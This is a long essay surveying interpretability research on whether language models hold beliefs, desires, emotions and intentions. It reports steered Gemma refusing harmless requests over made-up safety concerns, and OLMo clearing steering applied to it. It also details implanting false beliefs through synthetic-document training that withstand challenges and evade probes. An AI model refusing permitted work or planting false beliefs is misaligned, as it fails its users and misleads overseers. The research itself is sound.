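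The formula helps to explain this. For any other input k, the edit changes the output by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, so it has a large effect only on inputs that resemble k\* by this measure. An edit about where cheese comes from had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, though edits of this kind sometimes affected "cheddar" and "feta". Meng and colleagues point out that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with the landmark and the city reversed, so changing both takes two edits.

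Someone who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would stop placing it in Paris. The edited model therefore seems to have a new association between a name and a city rather than a new belief. This doesn't show that the unedited model had no belief about the tower. It may have stored the fact in several places, and the edit may have changed only one of them.

A successful edit is also poor evidence of where a fact was stored. Hase and colleagues compared causal tracing results with the success of ROME edits on 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. If editing worked by replacing the stored fact, it should have worked best in the layers where tracing located that fact. In the sixth layer, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success,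 and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Averaged over many facts, editing works best roughly where tracing has its largest effects, as Meng and colleagues found, but this doesn't hold for individual facts.

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit can override a fact without removing it. If a later layer adds 2 to the score for "Paris" and the edited layer adds 5 to the score for "Rome", the model outputs "Rome" even though the original fact is still stored. The edit has then created a new disposition and reveals little about the original one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the editing method ROME leaves a pattern in the weights that researchers can use to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact that changed.

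### Steering towards truthful answers

Steering doesn't change the model's weights, and it can affect answers on many subjects at once. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested steering in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), using the TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. They trained a linear probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in LLaMA-7B and selected the 48 heads whose probes best separated true answers from false ones. As the model generated an answer, they shifted the output of those heads toward the true answers. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised the truthfulness score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. Stronger steering made the answers less helpful, since a model can avoid falsehood by declining to answer.

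A general direction for truth doesn't contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so the model must already have had much of the information without using it in its normal answers. Kenneth Li and colleagues suggest that models may represent how likely something is to be true even while they output falsehoods. But the steering may instead have made the model write like a careful author. Farquhar and colleagues found that telling Chinchilla to avoid common myths, an instruction that also contained no answers, made probes on its activations more accurate. A stronger test would be whether the steered model also relies on the correct facts when it plans or calculates.

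The size of the shift also matters. The main experiments shifted each selected head by 15 times the standard deviation of its activations along the chosen direction. Natural text would almost never produce such a value, and the later layers were not trained on such values. The resulting output may therefore be weak evidence of how the model uses the same direction within its normal range.

Adding a smaller vector can also mislead, because it may act through a path the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in ordinary text, and later layers output "TRUE" when it is positive. The direction (1, 1) separates true sentences from false ones perfectly. Adding it to the activation for a false sentence, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1), so the model outputs "TRUE". The direction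 therefore works for both probing and steering, although the model never uses the information about truth.

Researchers could discover this by replacing the whole activation with the one the model produces for a true sentence, (1, 0), because the output wouldn't change. This is a reason to swap complete activations between runs rather than add vectors, though even a swap can produce a combination of activations that no text would produce.

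### Teaching a model something false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught models false facts by training them on documents instead of editing one matrix. For each fact, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F, they first described a world in which it is true, including supporting background and likely consequences. A language model then chose types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text of 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages and a tag at the start of each invented document helped stop the model from mentioning the fact in unrelated conversations.

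They compared this method with two others. The first put a persuasive instruction, the most effective of 20, before the conversation. The second was AlphaEdit, a more recent technique for editing weights directly. They then used three measures of what they call belief depth.

The first was generality, or whether the model uses the fact when the question doesn't mention it. They asked the model with the false cake fact to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Hotter ovens should affect all three. Document training and prompting both did well except on the most implausible facts, while AlphaEdit did poorly. Some of the success may come from the documents themselves, since they were generated from a description that already included consequences of the fact. Varied documents produced much better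 generality than paraphrases of the description. Even so, the model applied what it had read to programming tasks that looked nothing like the documents.

The second measure was whether the model kept to the false fact when challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that presented the false fact as true, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Document-trained models mostly kept to the fact and often argued back with details from the invented world, while prompted models often gave it up. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference to how well document-trained facts held up.

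The third measure was whether the model represented the false fact as it represents true ones. After either prompting or document training, ordinary truth probes usually marked the false fact as true and the original fact as false. Prompted models often gave up the false fact when challenged, so these probes evidently don't distinguish a belief from a premise the model has accepted for the conversation. This justifies Friedman and Duede's worry about acceptance, at least for this kind of probe.

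A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, into which the researchers implanted 20 true facts and 20 false ones. They trained probes to separate true from false across all but one subject, and tested them on the remaining one. The outcome for document training depended heavily on how plausible the fact was:

| Type of false fact | Example | When challenged | Could the stricter probes detect it? |
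|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept | No |
| Event the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly kept | In two of five cases |
| Technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly kept | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often given up | Yes |

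The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. This is a good example of what Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. But a probe detecting a false statement doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. When Slocum and colleagues examined one of the stricter probes, it seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement appeared, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

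*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests whether the fact has to be in the weights. The researchers trained a model on documents written as if the facts in a special block of the prompt were true, so that it would learn to treat new facts there as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the facts held up less well under repeated push-back than facts put in the weights by training on documents.

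Document training provides stronger evidence of belief than ROME does, because a single change affects what the model recommends, estimates and defends. The researchers created these states deliberately, but pretraining also teaches models to predict documents, on a far larger scale, so it probably gives many ordinary facts a similar role.

### Changing a step in the middle

People also combine beliefs to reach conclusions. Someone who believes that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin can name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers can use circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in 2025, to test whether a model identifies Texas as an intermediate step.

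The researchers train a sparse network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce what the model's feed-forward layers compute. For a given prompt, they work out how much each active feature in this network contributes to later features and to the output, and draw the result as a graph. They then test the graph by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" a more likely answer. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

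A program that had memorised the answer to this question would have no Texas step to replace. The result therefore supports the view that the model meets Fodor's condition that internal states should interact as they do in ordinary reasoning. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used an association between the cities as well as the two-step route.

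The experiment changes a concept within one computation. It doesn't make the model believe that Dallas is in California, because the weights are the same and the next question about Dallas will activate the Texas features again. Circuit tracing also relies on a substitute network that copies the original imperfectly, and the researchers reported that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

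### Asking the model whether it noticed

If models could report what they are thinking, as people often can, their reports might be useful evidence about their beliefs. But models are trained on many human descriptions of thoughts and feelings, and can produce similar descriptions whatever is happening inside them. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by adding a vector for a known concept to the model's activations and checking whether the model's report matches that concept.

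Lindsey made a vector for text in capitals by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capitals. He told Claude that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the vector to the residual stream, and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. Opus 4 and 4.1 were then Anthropic's most capable models, and with the best layer and strength they detected and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Without an injection, the standard versions of the Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed* adds that very strong injections made models fixate on the concept, and that some versions trained not to refuse requests often reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

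Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, must depend on that state, and must not be inferred from the model's earlier output. It must also come from an internal representation of the state, not just from an increase in the probability of a particular word. For example, if a researcher injects "love" and asks what the model is thinking about, the model might begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because the injection made that word more probable. Asking whether it notices anything unusual is a better test, since making "love" more probable doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Even so, this test gives only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

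He also tested a more ordinary kind of self-knowledge. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

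Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of trials and Llama in 31.7 percent, with no false reports in a few dozen trials without an injection. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14 percent of trials at any layer. If the models could partly identify the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, but 74.8 percent of Qwen's 4,733 specific wrong guesses were "apple".

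In their second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald put the concept word in the model's own side of the conversation before the question. At one layer, this raised how often Qwen named the concept correctly from 6.1 to 23.8 percent. The largest gain in detection at any layer was smaller, from 22.7 to 34.1 percent. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is by other means. Correct guesses may come from the injection itself, which makes the concept's name more likely to appear.

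The control questions show that an injection can easily produce a misleading "yes". In 29 percent of trials at one of the settings with the best evidence for detection, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than for the main question, but at many other layers Qwen was just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

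Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models couldn't reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to the input text. This suggests that they detect anomalies in general. A model that responds the same way to a strange prompt and a strange activation is sensitive to its internal states, but that doesn't amount to knowing its own thoughts. Antipov (2026), in *Внутри Claude кто-то побывал. Он засёк вторжение сам*, a Russian news report, describes similar findings from follow-up work at Anthropic. Inside a model, one group of components responds to departures from normal activity, and another influences whether the model reports them.

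Other experiments suggest that models have access to more than a general signal that something is unusual. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports that models could identify which of ten sentences had received an injection up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. They could also tell which of two injections was stronger 83 percent of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after the early layers.

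*Latent Introspection* (2026) studies a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that almost always denied that a concept had been injected. The researchers applied the output matrix to activations from intermediate layers to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. These predictions showed clear signs of detection until the final layers weakened them. Adding an explanation of how models might introspect raised the detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. It also raised the mutual information between the injected concept and the one the model chose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification among nine equally common concepts would give 3.17 bits, so the model had some information about which concept was injected.

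Lederman and Mahowald object that this kind of experiment doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being more likely to produce its name. The explanation in the prompt also may not have informed the model of anything. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* reports that vague, poetic and even incorrect explanations of the mechanism had similar effects.

Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that researchers disagree even about human introspection, which some link closely to consciousness and others consider an illusion. A model could have beliefs without being able to report them, as many animals presumably do, so failing these tests is weak evidence against belief. Passing them would make a model's statements about its beliefs more credible, but only if the model could identify the content of its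 states. A model's ability to detect an unusual activation doesn't show whether it believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reran many of the injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He concluded that other explanations account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models whose activations only their developers can alter, so he thinks it is up to the developers to show that these models are different.

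## Evidence about preferences, emotions and intentions

Researchers have to infer a language model's wants from its choices, because there is no independent record of its wants. They then look for activations that predict those choices.

Researchers also have to work out whose wants a vector represents. Representing that a thirsty man in a desert wants water helps a model continue a story about him. A probe trained on many such stories might find a direction for "this is wanted" in a model that wants nothing. Steering may not settle whose want it is, because whatever the model represents about a character affects what it writes for that character. If researchers strengthen the vector for the man's thirst, the model will probably write that he hurries to the well. In Anscombe's example, the shopper's list directs what he buys and the detective's separate list records it, but in a language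 model the same vector can describe what a character wants and direct the output accordingly.

### What a desire has to do

Under Chalmers's belief-desire-action principle, a desire must produce different actions when beliefs change. Friedman and Duede find a similar standard in work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini on language agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions. By that standard, a desire must have content that the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy, must have effects, and must largely fit common-sense generalisations about desire.

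Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that language models do have desires, use a looser standard from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. A system has desires if it shows enough of these eight features:

1. It tends to do whatever it believes is likely to bring about what it desires.
2. It tends to take pleasure when it seems to have what it desires, and displeasure when it seems not to.
3. It tends to believe that what it desires is good.
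4. It tends to attend to reasons for having what it desires.
5. It tends to desire what is good.
6. It tends to desire what it needs to survive and reproduce.
7. It normally desires pleasure and is averse to pain.
8. Information about whether it has what it desires tends to capture its attention.

No single feature on the list is essential to desire. For example, a man with depression may want to see his friends but take no pleasure in seeing them. The list therefore doesn't rule out desires in a system that feels nothing and cannot reproduce, but it doesn't specify how many features are enough.

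### Turning choices into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' choices were consistent with one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each of 23 models which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

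They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. In the statistical model they used, the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into a probability of 0.5 and 1 into 0.84. Suppose a model chooses a parrot over a goldfish 69 percent of the time, and a goldfish over a houseplant 69 percent of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the denominator is 1, and average utilities of 1 for the parrot, 0.5 for the goldfish and 0 for the houseplant reproduce both results. They also predict that the model will choose the parrot over the houseplant 84 percent of the time. If it usually chose the houseplant instead, its preferences would be circular, and no set of utilities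 could fit them.

Choosing by coin toss would produce circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, and did so better in larger models.

Some of the other tests come closer to measuring desire. People value some things as means to others, so Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to either of two endings. In larger models, each starting situation's utility was closer to the one predicted from the values and likelihoods of its possible endings. The fit was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic likelihoods. They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with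 the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

These are mostly stated preferences, since no model actually received or lost the things it was asked about. A model could answer consistently because it has a consistent idea of what somebody else would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B simulate the preferences of American politicians, which it could do without sharing them, and compared the resulting utilities with those of the models. The utilities of different models also became more alike as the models grew, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. This would also be expected if the models were all learning the same things about human preferences.

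The utilities are not simply the opinions that a polite assistant would express, however. For quantities of a good, such as lives saved in a country, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

If the curves for two goods have the same a and their values of b differ by 2.3a, ten units of one good are worth one unit of the other. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, though the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

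*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) cites a study by Luhan Mikaelson and colleagues in which models had graded preferences about outcomes specific to AI, but these preferences were often incoherent.

### A vector for preference

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and had each model pick one and do it. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, real users' requests and harmful requests. The researchers fitted utilities to the models' choices and trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activation at the end of its prompt. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

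They asked whether this vector is an evaluative representation, one that represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Representing ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. They required the vector to predict the model's choices, to give different readings when the model's evaluation changed, and to change the choices when they steered with it.

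On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers tested the probe on a topic left out of its training data, the correlation was still 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. The probe could have predicted utilities just by learning what each task was about, since models generally prefer writing stories to helping with fraud. To check this, the researchers trained a similar probe on vectors from a separate program that encodes the content of a text. This second probe predicted the utilities less well, especially on topics left out of its training.

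The next experiment kept the task fixed and changed the context. Adding "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt changed both the readings for tasks about cheese and the model's choices, and the two sets of changes had a correlation of about 0.95. In a harder version, the prompt gave the model a love of maths and a dislike of cheese, or the reverse, and the task was a maths problem about cheese. Such a prompt doesn't determine which preference should prevail, but the readings still followed the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.88.

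They also told the models to play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. Ordinarily, Gemma's average reading was 4.52 points lower for harmful tasks than for harmless ones on the same subject. When it played Kross, the reading for harmful tasks was 1.15 points higher. The difference did not reverse in readings from the probe trained on the text-encoding program's vectors. The reversal occurred only in Gemma, at the end of a reply that carried out the task. In Qwen, the difference shrank towards zero without changing sign.

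In the steering test, they added the preference vector at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. Using a vector 6 percent as long as a typical activation, they could move the probability that Gemma chose a given task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent by switching the sign. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The methods they tried had no comparable effect on Qwen, although the probe's predictions were better for Qwen than for Gemma.

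Some of these results carried over from one persona to another. Gilg and colleagues compared Gemma's default persona, the helpful Assistant, with six others, including a mathematician, a slacker and Kross. Kross's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that only predicted what the Assistant would like should have done worse than chance on Kross. Instead, the Assistant's probe had a correlation of 0.24 with Kross's utilities. This correlation is weak, accounting for about 6 percent of the variation, but in all 42 pairings of training and test personas, the probes did better than the similarity of the two personas' utilities would predict. Steering with the Assistant's vector also controlled the other personas' choices.

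Probes gave mixed results on personas created by further training. A probe trained on the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B worked on versions with particular characters, such as a sarcastic one. But probes trained on the default Qwen barely worked on a version trained to be a sadist, and vice versa.

The vector might track obedience to the instruction to play a character. Gilg and colleagues answer that steering could make Kross choose helpful tasks, against his instructions. They do not rule out that steering makes a task more salient in some other way. But steering also had effects when the model had no options to compare. With negative steering, Gemma refused harmless requests and cited made-up safety concerns. With strong positive steering, it refused some work as beneath it, and its rating of its own willingness on a ten-point scale rose from 0 to 12.

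The probe also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen, which complicates the interpretation. Keeling and Street warned of the reverse problem, that a probe for belief might detect desire. The Assistant may prefer to say true things, or the vector may represent a general approval that applies to both accurate statements and attractive tasks. Gilg and colleagues cite a study of another Qwen model in which a single direction controlled judgments of both value and truth. Such a direction would not by itself be a belief or a desire, since the two have opposite directions of fit.

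### Two meaningless zones

If a model cares about its own states, it should avoid whatever it associates with bad ones. Berg and Kaiser tested this with a method similar to an animal experiment in which a rat receives a drug in one chamber and researchers later check whether it returns there. They first made a vector for valence, or how good or bad a state is. They averaged a model's activations over short passages depicting states such as contentment and relief, subtracted the average for passages depicting states such as dread and frustration, and removed the main directions along which neutral passages vary.

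In each session, the researchers told the model six times that it was in one zone, such as "Zone K7", and six times that it was in another, such as "Zone M2". Each time, the model wrote a few sentences about its experience there. The researchers steered it with the valence vector during its visits to only one of the zones. Then they switched the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in.

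Models tended to choose a zone if the steering there had been positive and avoid it if the steering had been negative. But a model steered towards dread writes about flickering lights and oppressive silence, and those words are still in the conversation when it chooses, so the words themselves could influence its choice. Berg and Kaiser therefore ran another version in which the model wrote all its passages without steering. They then passed the finished text through the model again and steered only at the positions belonging to one zone.

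This works because the program stores the keys and values from earlier positions, so that attention can use them without computing them again. The stored numbers, called the KV cache, retain the effects of steering after it stops. The words were identical in every condition, and only the cache differed. Berg and Kaiser measured the preference for the steered zone S over the unsteered zone U as

m = log p(S) − log p(U)

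If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 with an ordinary cache and 0.6 and 0.4 with a steered one, m rises from 0 to 0.41, so the hidden effect is 0.41.

In the openly available model OLMo-2-32B, m rose steadily as steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive. The effect was robust in five of the seven models tested. Gemma-3-27B, whose choices between tasks Gilg and colleagues could control almost completely, was one of the two exceptions. Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. In the five models with a robust effect, directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow also had smaller effects than valence. The effect reversed when the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid. Most models could still repeat the earlier passages accurately, so the steering had not simply damaged their record of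 the text.

Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo from successive stages of training to find out when this behaviour arises. The effect was nearly absent in the base model and still small after training on example responses. It appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better of two responses more probable. The valence vectors from all stages were almost parallel, so preference optimisation seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices. But openly cheerful or gloomy passages also had little effect on the base model's choices, so it may not have treated the final question as a choice. In that case, post-training might have taught the model to choose pleasant things in general rather than to care about its own states.

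Another experiment counts against the idea that the models were acting on how a visit had felt to them. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that someone called Maya visited the zones, and steered the models during her visits. In all three models tested, this moved the model's choice 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering during its own visits did. Steering also changed the models' predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone and had no reason to prefer one. Steering seems to make the model represent the zone itself as good or bad, regardless of who visits it.

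The researchers also let OLMo control its own steering. They told it that they had applied an unexplained "adjustment", then gave it one tool to apply the adjustment and another to clear it. OLMo cleared strong negative steering on about 35 percent of turns and half-strength negative steering on 21 percent, compared with 4 to 5 percent for positive steering and about 7 percent for random directions. It was only slightly more likely to apply the adjustment after strong positive steering (13.5 percent of conversations) than after no steering (10 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

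The model may have cleared the adjustment out of aversion to the bad state, or because it could read its own gloomy output and the text looked faulty. Repeating the experiment with the visible text held constant, as in the zone experiment, would help to separate these explanations.

### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting vectors responded to situations as well as words. When a user claimed to feel great after taking a painkiller, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was dangerous than if it was safe.

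To relate the vectors to preferences, the researchers asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, covering every pair in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. An activity's score had a correlation of 0.71 with the activation of the "blissful" vector at the words for that activity, and −0.74 with the activation of the "hostile" vector.

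Steering with the "blissful" vector on the words for half of the activities raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, these changes would move an even chance of winning to 77 percent and 15 percent, respectively. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector closely matched how well that vector had predicted preferences before steering.

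The emotion vectors came from stories about other people, and they usually represent whichever emotion matters at that point in the text. At the end of a user's message, they often reflect the user's emotion. They predict the emotional tone of Claude's reply much better at the last token before the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a vector that tracks a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, even when that emotion isn't relevant. Their best candidate worked on dialogues like those in its training data, but in ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. They suggest that a lasting state, if there is one, could be implicit in the cached keys and values, where attention can retrieve it.

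They say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person with the emotion and depend on these vectors. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that an animal's emotions reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation, while Claude's vectors change its output without reorganising these. If that is right, the vectors lack one of Schroeder's features of desire, which is that relevant information captures attention.

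### Desires, evaluations or descriptions

The simplest explanation of many of these results is that models have learned descriptions of what humans want and feel, and that these descriptions affect what the models write. This accounts for emotion vectors derived from stories, utilities that a model can produce on a politician's behalf, and the predictions about Sam. But it is compatible with the models having desires. A representationalist defines a desire by its content and causal role, and a description of what the Assistant wants could have that role if it regularly determined what the model does as the Assistant. On a teleological theory, training could also give the vectors a new function. Pretraining favoured them because they helped predict what people in texts would do, and preference optimisation may then have favoured their connection to the model's own choices.

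Gemma's preference vector is better described as an evaluation, because its readings change with the persona even when the task stays the same, and because altering the vector changes the model's choice. An evaluation can still exist without a desire. For example, the marks a judge gives at a cookery competition decide who wins, but the judge can give a cake full marks without wanting another bite.

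None of the steering experiments tested how these vectors interact with beliefs, because none changed what the model took to be the means to an end. Researchers could tell Gemma that the wiring of two buttons has been swapped, so that the one marked "poem" produces a spreadsheet and the one marked "spreadsheet" produces a poem. They could then apply the steering vector to the description of the poem as an outcome. If Gemma wants the poem, it should press the button marked "spreadsheet". Pressing the button marked "poem" would mean that the vector only makes anything labelled with that word more attractive. The taxi model trained on random walks passed a simple version of this test, since changing its represented location made it choose a different turn towards the same destination.

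Berg and Kaiser cite two recent studies that come closer to desire. Andy Han and colleagues compared activations from rewarded and punished attempts at a neutral task. The difference aligned with positive and negative emotion concepts, tracked whether the model was achieving its goal, and affected whether it backtracked. Backtracking when things go badly is part of pursuing a goal, so the difference does more than rate options. In 25 open models, Valen Tagliabue and colleagues found a pain-related direction that responded to harm directed at the model but not to harm directed at the user. The valence vector in the zone experiment did not distinguish between the model and Maya.

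### Function vectors and planned rhymes

An intention, unlike a desire, settles what to do. Someone can want to spend Friday in both Paris and Rome, but can't sensibly intend both. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) summarises the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which intentions store the results of deliberation, commit a person to act on them, and help that person coordinate with their future self. Once someone intends to be in Paris on Friday, they can arrange to meet a friend there.

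Friedman and Duede list five conditions for intentions that the philosopher Iwan Williams draws from this tradition. An intention functions to make the world match its content. It can concern the distant future. Its content can be abstract, so that many different actions would satisfy it. It involves commitment, meaning that it fits with other intentions, remains fairly stable, and ends deliberation. It also plays a central part in planning. Williams applies these conditions to two kinds of representation in language models.

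One kind is the function vector. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model will usually continue with "slow" without being told to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of such a task. To extract it, researchers average each of these heads' output over many prompts that demonstrate the task, then add the averages. When they add the resulting vector to the activations for a new prompt without any examples, the model still performs the task. The vector triggers a procedure that gives a different answer for each word, rather than containing a specific answer such as "slow".

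Function vectors seem to depend on the format of the question, whereas a person's intention to give the opposite of whatever word comes next would be the same whether they had to write the answer or tick a box. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The paper also found other vectors that represent the concept more consistently across formats, so the vectors that most strongly cause the model to do the task are not the ones that represent the concept most abstractly.

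Williams's other candidate comes from the circuit-tracing work of Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the features for that word, it wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

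Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found similar behaviour in much smaller models, some with only one billion weights. Steering at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme at the end of the second and the words leading up to it. The change in those earlier words is important evidence of planning, because if the vector only made "rabbit" more probable as the last word, we would not expect the model to produce a verb or adjective that suits "rabbit" beforehand. *Axes of Planning in LLMs*, a literature review, warns that researchers mean several different things by "planning". This experiment is evidence of planning only in the modest sense that a represented end affects the steps towards it.

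His summary on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page calls the result mixed, because the representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human ones in important ways. The rhyme features satisfy the first condition well, because their role is to bring about a line that ends in a particular word. But that word is only about ten words ahead, and it is unclear whether the features involve commitment. With "rabbit" and "habit" both active at the line break, the model seems not to have settled on an ending, while a person who has formed an intention has normally stopped deliberating.

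One reply is that people also have backup plans. A commuter may know which bus to catch if the train is cancelled and still intend to take the train. The model's switch to "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit" fits this description. But the commuter takes the bus only if something goes wrong with the train, while two active features could just as well represent two options, neither of which the model has selected yet.

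To tell a settled intention from a forecast, researchers would have to track the features as the model writes the line. They could replace a few words of the half-written line with others that make "habit" slightly easier to reach but still allow "rabbit". A model that intended to end with "rabbit" should usually still do so, and should switch only when the new words rule "rabbit" out. If it switched whenever "habit" became a little more probable, it would have had only a forecast of how the line might end.

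## What behaviour shows without looking inside

Researchers could run much of the "rabbit" test without reading any activations, by editing the half-written line and seeing which word Claude ends it with. Interpretationists think such evidence is enough to attribute beliefs and desires, and that it is a mistake to search for them in a model's vectors. Their view is plausible only if attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do.

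### One number and sixteen questions

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) presents a test of whether a model's behaviour supports attributing beliefs to it. The paper treats a belief as a hidden number that researchers can infer from some of the model's answers and use to predict the others. Suppose this number is 30 percent for the claim that a patient has kidney disease. The model should report a probability near 30 percent when asked, recommend screening under a rule to screen everyone above 20 percent, and decline an even-odds bet that the patient is ill. If no single number fits all these answers, "belief" is a poor description of whatever produces them.

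They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model received survey data about a patient, such as age and smoking habits, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to find out who is secretly working against them, and the unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment that compared two conditions, and had to judge which one produced the higher average result.

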